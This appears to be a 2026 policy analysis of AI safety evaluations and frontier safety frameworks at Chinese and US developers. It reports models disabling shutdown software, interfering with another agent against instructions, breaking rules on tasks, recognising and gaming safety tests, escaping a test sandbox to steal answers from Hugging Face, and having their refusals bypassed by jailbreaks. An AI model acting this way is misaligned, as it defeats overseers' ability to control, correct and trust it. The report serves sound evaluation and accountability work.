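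The newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request in FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, but deliberate attacks almost always got past its refusals. DeepSeek has evidently trained the model to refuse. That would stop a careless or impulsive user, but a determined one could still get help.

GLM-5.3 has done no better in the tests published so far. Irregular, an AI security research company, tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters report, says GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of the offensive tasks. It completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different assessment.

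The lack of refusals is striking because Z.ai had said that it trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But simulated attacks are a normal part of defensive work, and a model that refused them all would be of little use to security staff. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* describes how Hugging Face, while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's model, turned to a Chinese open-weight model because the commercial US models it tried first would not analyse some of the malicious code. Axios identifies the Chinese model as GLM-5.2. A developer could reasonably allow such work, but it would then need some other way to stop attackers from using the model.

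Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 and said in September that the model had produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for its own Mythos model, and that relatively simple techniques could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason for some caution, but Irregular's findings are consistent with Anthropic's. Anyone can now download GLM-5.3, whereas Anthropic restricts access to Mythos because it fears misuse.

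Government testers reached a similar conclusion about Moonshot's Kimi K3. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the model in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to release its weights. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive operations.

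One test measured how far models got in a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5. The network had no active defenders and included a route deliberately built in for the attacker, so a real company would usually be a harder target.

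These figures compare the models' abilities, not their safeguards. The testers switched off the US models' external safeguards to measure everything the models could do, so the results don't show whether an ordinary customer could get those models to attack a network.

US safeguards are not secure either. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found vulnerabilities even in the best-protected models, although attackers now need much more time and skill. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. The effort required is a better measure than whether a jailbreak exists, since most people won't manage one that takes an expert many hours. None of the published tests of GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives a comparable figure, but the phrase "relatively simple techniques" suggests that the effort was low.

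### Whether the models stay under control

Refusals are meant to stop people from misusing a model, so other safeguards are needed to stop an AI agent from exceeding its instructions when nobody is trying to misuse it. DeepSeek's latest model has become better at staying within its instructions.

The Beijing group Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of agents based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Fangcun found the model safer than earlier V4 versions in several scenarios, including ones about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when the model was warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. In one long task, the model also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite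 instructions not to interfere.

The fall from 39% to 2% shows that the model usually follows a clear instruction on this point, so an operator can reduce the risk with one line of instructions, but only if they think to include it. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service and received no money, computing power or special access from the company. Fangcun's results are good evidence about what customers were using, but they do not show whether DeepSeek ran such tests itself.

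Irregular found a related problem in GLM-5.3. The model repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after researchers had told it not to. An evaluator who checked only the answers would have missed this.

Reuters has identified at least 20 studies and evaluations that document deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents built on Chinese models. It found no evidence that any of these agents had independently escaped its operators' control, as some agents at US companies have. This counts somewhat in the Chinese firms' favour, but firms that publish so little about safety might not report an escape, and their models have generally been less capable. In its 2026 evaluation, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. NIST later put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US systems in cybersecurity.

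All of these results may be too favourable, because models increasingly recognise tests. Fangcun warned that DeepSeek's model often seemed to detect that it was being evaluated, and might behave differently in normal use. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu with fictional scenarios that threatened a model's goals or its continued operation. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that the Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the US level within a few months. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored almost 80% on this measure, so the problem affects the evidence on US models too.

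### A common test for Chinese and US models

Most of these tests cover one model at a time, and their methods differ too much for a ranking. On December 1, 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that applies the same tests to 56 models. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains how the index works.

The score combines five evaluations. Four adapt public tests, and the company designed the fifth to check whether models still refuse under common jailbreaking techniques. The requests include harmful ones and harmless ones on the same subjects. The score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model could get the top score by refusing everything.

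Artificial Analysis uses only harmful requests that almost everyone would condemn, including those involving cyberattacks, threats to children, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It leaves out political content and bias, where the correct response is a matter of judgement. This makes the comparison fairer to Chinese developers, who must follow their government's rules on political content.

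Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with any filters in place. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without filters, because a motivated attacker could do the same. For GLM-5.3, the test would cover only the refusal training, and not the other two protections that Z.ai named, request screening and monitoring of the model's work.

This is a sensible way to measure what a model's release makes possible. It is less useful for judging the developer's own service, where filters may block requests that the model would answer. A low score for an open-weight model might mean that its developer trained it poorly or relied on filters that do not come with the weights. To grade a Chinese firm's safeguards as a whole, a reviewer would also need to test its official service, as Fangcun did with DeepSeek.

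### Safeguards that users can remove

After releasing a closed model, a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic can still add a filter, suspend a customer or restrict a dangerous function. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers without the developer's filters and monitors, and they can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) made this point about GLM-5.2, and Z.ai acknowledged when it announced GLM-5.3 that it could not control how people modified or used the released model.

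A developer's safeguards can therefore be adequate for customers of its service but do almost nothing to stop an attacker. Even excellent refusal training would not fully solve the problem. Z.ai's model card recorded about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month, and the company could not recall those copies if it discovered a new danger.

The size of GLM-5.3 limits who can run it. Cornelißen notes that even the most heavily compressed version is 217 gigabytes, and that this much compression noticeably reduces the model's quality. Anyone who can afford the hardware could also pay for a commercial model, so he thinks the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest. But he points out that no provider can block someone who runs their own copy, which would matter a great deal to a criminal group that commercial providers kept shutting out.

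There are also good arguments for releasing weights. Open weights let independent researchers study a model's dangers and defenders work without waiting for a company's permission. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offers to scan open-source projects for free. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist quoted by Hall, doubts that restricting US developers would keep similar abilities from malicious users elsewhere.

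A developer that wants to publish a model's weights has to rely on safeguards that work before release or keep working afterward. It can delay publication while defenders fix flaws, as Z.ai did for two weeks. It can also weaken the dangerous ability itself, as Moonshot did with the successor to Kimi K3. This may last longer than refusal training, because an attacker would have to teach the model the missing skill rather than just remove its refusals. Or the developer can keep its most dangerous model closed. Each option has drawbacks for the developer, and the options with the fewest drawbacks are likely to be the weakest safeguards.

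### How this evidence would change the grades

If the Index's reviewers used this evidence in place of company documents, Z.ai's grades would change the most, with some rising and others falling. This is a judgement, because the reviewers have not published a rule for converting such evidence into grades.

| Domain | July grades (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek) | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | F, F, F | Raise Z.ai to about a D |
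| Current Harms | C-, C-, D- | Lower Z.ai to about a D |
| Safety Frameworks, if graded on practice | D-, D-, F | Raise Z.ai to a D |
| Existential Safety | F, F, F | No change |
| Governance and Accountability | F, D-, F | No change |
| Information Sharing | D, D, D- | No change |

Z.ai deserves some credit in Risk Assessment because it tested its flagship model for a dangerous cybersecurity ability, published the scores and gave security partners access before releasing the weights. Its grade should still be low, perhaps a D, because it published no scores for other dangerous abilities and the model card has nothing on biological weapons or loss of control.

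In the Current Harms domain, the tests by Irregular and Anthropic suggest that GLM-5.3's safeguards deserve a grade lower than C-. The reduction should be limited, because the domain also includes subjects such as privacy and watermarking, which these tests did not cover. DeepSeek improved in Fangcun's tests, but its refusals still fail under attack, so its D- seems about right.

Z.ai might also earn a little more than a D- for delaying GLM-5.3 if reviewers graded Safety Frameworks on what companies do. The company recognised a risk, postponed the release and named some protections, although it never said what would count as safe enough.

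Based on the points for each letter grade, these three changes would raise Z.ai's overall score by about 0.10, from 0.88 to 0.98. Z.ai would still have a D- and be more than a full point behind Google DeepMind. Reviewers who graded on behaviour would also have to consider the US companies' failures, including the Hugging Face break-in. Lowering OpenAI's grade by one full letter in one domain would lower its overall score by about 0.17 points, which is also small compared with the gap.

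DeepSeek's grades would improve little in the other categories. Outsiders ran the tests that showed its progress, so reviewers could not credit the company with assessing risks itself. Better behaviour when facing shutdown could reflect useful research on keeping AI under control, but DeepSeek would need to explain what it did before reviewers could give it credit in Existential Safety. The SemiAnalysis count is no reason to raise any of the three firms' grades in Information Sharing.

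Alibaba Cloud's grades would stay the same for lack of evidence. In Z.ai's tests, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scored 78.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so it is quite capable of finding security flaws. None of the recent outside tests described here measured how well its safeguards would stop someone from using that ability. If Alibaba has tested this privately and the results are good, it has more to gain from publishing them than either of the other two firms, whose weaknesses outsiders have already documented.

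## Does publishing a framework show that a developer is safer?

Publishing a framework is only weak evidence that a developer is safer. It makes the developer easier to hold to account, and some companies seem to have built safeguards because of their frameworks. But companies have also rewritten commitments that became hard to keep, and outsiders know little about how closely they follow the rest. Raters should therefore give little credit for having a framework, more for what it contains, and most for evidence that the company acts on it.

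### What a written commitment can achieve

A company that decides in advance how to handle a dangerous model does so before it knows how much money the model could earn. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) applies this argument to the Seoul commitments, whose signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. By November 2025, eight of the 20 companies had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI).

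A framework can also prompt safety work inside a company. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It began using these filters on relevant models in May 2025. OpenAI says its framework guided it in June 2025, when it expanded testing and strengthened safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

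These are the companies' own accounts, and nobody knows what they would have done without a framework. Z.ai had no framework and still delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. But the filters do exist, and Anthropic had publicly committed to building them before its models needed them.

The clearest benefit of publishing a framework is that outsiders can catch a broken promise. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and its framework requires such models to have safeguards against deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the rule applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

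The complaint did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its rule, but it led the company to explain itself publicly. It also raised a legal question, because California prohibits large developers from making misleading statements about their compliance. Nobody could bring a similar complaint against Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, because none of them has said what it would do with a dangerous model.

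### Where the commitments are weak

The Index's reviewers found serious weaknesses even in the best frameworks. Few have numerical thresholds, and almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI's leaders can override their safety advisers, Google DeepMind has no clear decision-maker for safety concerns, and Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases. As a result, the people who want to release a model often also decide whether it is too dangerous.

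The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. OpenAI's April 2025 revision dropped that limit and added the exception for comparable models from rivals, according to Fortune (2025).

A company has reason to want such an exception, because if it stops and its rivals do not, it loses business while the danger remains. But when every company makes its restraint depend on the others, one reckless developer can release all of them from their promises.

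### How Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. If a model reached a new level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, that the pledge always had an exception. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to cases where any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

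Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the implied promise to pause. Anthropic still commits to some safeguards whatever its rivals do, mainly the protections it already had against chemical and biological misuse. It now presents more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry. One is security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights.

Anthropic also raised its next threshold for models that can do AI research. Previously, if a model could replace an entry-level remote researcher, the company would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is AI that compresses two years of progress into one, and if a model crosses it, Anthropic only has to pursue the relevant goals on its own safety roadmap, which it does not treat as binding. In exchange, the company promised to publish a report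 every three to six months explaining the risks from its models, including some it uses only internally, and its reasons for going ahead.

One reason Anthropic gives is that the old thresholds were hard to apply. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. The company also argues that no developer could meet the strictest requirements alone, and that falling behind would leave Anthropic unable to do useful safety research. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced it to pause.

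Critics saw Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a broken promise. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider all AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Williams and Freund, who had already thought a pause unlikely, disliked the change at first but came to see it as better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would not have kept.

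A later revision, described in the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), clarifies that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Any company has that freedom, and stating it gives outsiders nothing to check.

Anthropic followed its policy when the safeguards were manageable and rewrote the more demanding requirements before they applied. The May 2025 version implied a degree of restraint that the company gave up nine months later. OpenAI's delays to Astra are better evidence that a developer can follow its framework when doing so is difficult, although OpenAI itself decided when the model had crossed the threshold.

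The Index's grades barely reflect this problem. Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ in December 2025 to a B- in July 2026, even though one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The new reporting duties and a slightly different panel may explain the rise, but a company can evidently improve its grade while withdrawing its most important promise.

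### Whether companies follow their frameworks

Little research directly addresses this question, partly because the frameworks are hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concludes that the frameworks' vague wording often makes it difficult to tell whether a company has kept a commitment.

In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found a few lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Few companies publish such admissions, but a company reviewing itself may overlook more serious failures.

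*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined older pledges by companies to the US government. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) summarises the results as inconsistent, with companies doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights. Some of the difference may lie in what companies disclose, since outsiders can see a watermark more easily than a company's internal security. But weight security is central to most frameworks, so the result is not reassuring.

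The most detailed study, *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), examines whether commitments last from one version of a framework to the next. Zhu collected every available version of the frameworks from the 12 developers that had published one. Seven had released more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment required, such as who had to act or at what threshold.

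Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. These changes affected roughly four in ten of the commitments in the earlier versions. Companies also added 173 new commitments, so if every addition counts as a strengthening, slightly under half of all the changes were for the worse. When Anthropic moved to version 3.0, it weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 56 of its 69 existing commitments and added 26 new ones.

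Zhu then checked whether the companies' announcements and changelogs disclosed the changes. For 64% of material changes, readers could not learn which commitment had changed and in what direction, though in about half of these cases the company mentioned the general subject. Companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure of a doubling from its threshold for AI that accelerates research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. These figures exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions.

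AI models did much of the coding in this study, and nobody other than Zhu checked it by hand. Models that recoded a sample disagreed on some details but found the same overall pattern. Weaker wording in a framework does not always mean weaker practice. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard when it introduced version 3.0 of its framework.

### What the 2026 incidents show

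The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested OpenAI's framework more severely than the February complaint had. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that two OpenAI models escaped a locked-down test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Several experts believed this met OpenAI's definition of Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development.

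OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models met the definition. The head of the Midas Project thought they did on a plain reading of the framework, but he acknowledged room for dispute about how severe the exploited flaws had to be. The models had also reportedly worked on their own for days. In February, OpenAI had said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this kind of long-range independence.

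Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). So the two companies with the highest framework grades in the Index had both failed to contain their models.

These failures do not show that companies with frameworks are less safe than others. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the most capable models, and more capable models are more likely to escape a test environment. Both companies also disclosed what had happened, which a less open company might not have done. A fair comparison would require counting incidents per test at companies with and without frameworks, and nobody has done that.

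### Do companies with better frameworks get better results?

The July 2026 scorecard allows a rough check of whether frameworks make products safer. If they do, companies with good grades for Safety Frameworks should also have good grades for Current Harms, the domain that relies most on outside tests and recorded incidents. A correlation measures how closely the two sets of grades move together, from −1 (in opposite directions) through 0 (no consistent relationship) to 1 (perfectly together).

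With the letter grades converted to points, the correlation across all nine companies is about 0.7, which is fairly strong. Much of this correlation comes from the three US leaders, which do well in both domains. Among the other six companies, the correlation is only about 0.1. Meta and xAI, the two of those six with frameworks, average 0.35 points for Current Harms, while the four without frameworks average 1.03.

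Among the five companies that have frameworks, however, the correlation is 0.96. This fits the idea that the quality of a framework is more informative about a company than its existence. But five companies are very few, and striking patterns are easy to find when looking at one small group after another.

These figures are all weak evidence. The correlation of 0.1 among six companies has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.8 to 0.8. Leaving out Mistral changes the correlation to −0.2, and leaving out xAI changes it to 0.3. Even for all nine companies, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9.

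The grades also come from a single panel. A reviewer impressed by a company's framework might have graded its other work more generously. Outsiders cannot test for this because individual grades are confidential. Axios points out that several panel members share strong concerns about advanced AI, so they may value the same kinds of evidence.

Even a reliable correlation would not show that frameworks cause better results, because wealthy companies can afford both policy staff to write a good framework and engineers to build good safeguards. Current Harms is also an imperfect test of frameworks because it covers matters such as privacy and child safety, while frameworks are meant to prevent rare disasters, which would not show up in a company's record until one happened.

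### Three ways to score a framework

A rating can reward a company for having a framework, for the quality of the framework, or for evidence that the company followed it. The choice makes a considerable difference to Z.ai, xAI and Anthropic:

| Basis of the score | Z.ai | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a framework | None | Full marks | Full marks |
| Quality of the framework | None, or a little for pledges | Low | Highest of the nine companies |
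| Evidence of following it | Nothing to check | Low | Fairly high, with a deduction for weakened pledges |

Scoring companies only on whether they have a framework is simple, but it rewards a thin document as much as a good one. If the Index gave every company with a framework an A+ in that domain and every other company a zero, xAI's overall score would rise from 0.65 to between 1.15 and 1.20. xAI would move from seventh place to fifth, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, without changing its conduct.

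Scoring frameworks for quality, as the Index and SaferAI do, separates xAI from Anthropic much better than checking whether each company has published one. But the scores are based on what a company promises, so it can get credit for years for a strict rule and then drop the rule shortly before it would apply.

Evidence that a developer follows its framework is closest to what a reader wants to know. xAI would score badly on this because it released Grok 4 without the safety report it had promised. Anthropic could cite the safeguards it introduced in 2025 and the yearly outside review of its main procedural commitments, but it should lose marks for removing its pledge to pause. Z.ai has no framework to follow, so even its delay of GLM-5.3 could not count as adherence.

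The grade cannot depend on adherence alone, because a company could get a perfect score by promising almost nothing. One solution is to multiply the framework's quality grade by the share of checkable commitments that the company kept. A framework worth 2.7 points would then earn about 2.0 if the company kept three quarters of those commitments, while a framework worth 1.0 could never earn more than 1.0. Reviewers would have to use the version in force at the start of the rating period, so that the company could not improve its score by deleting a commitment it was about to break.

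The present weight of one sixth would be reasonable for a score of this kind. It is too high for a score based on the text alone, because companies often weaken their commitments and little is known about whether they keep them. A safety rating should give more weight to what a company does than to what it has promised, so about half the present weight would be fairer, with the other half going to tests of models and safeguards. The exact figure is a matter of judgement.
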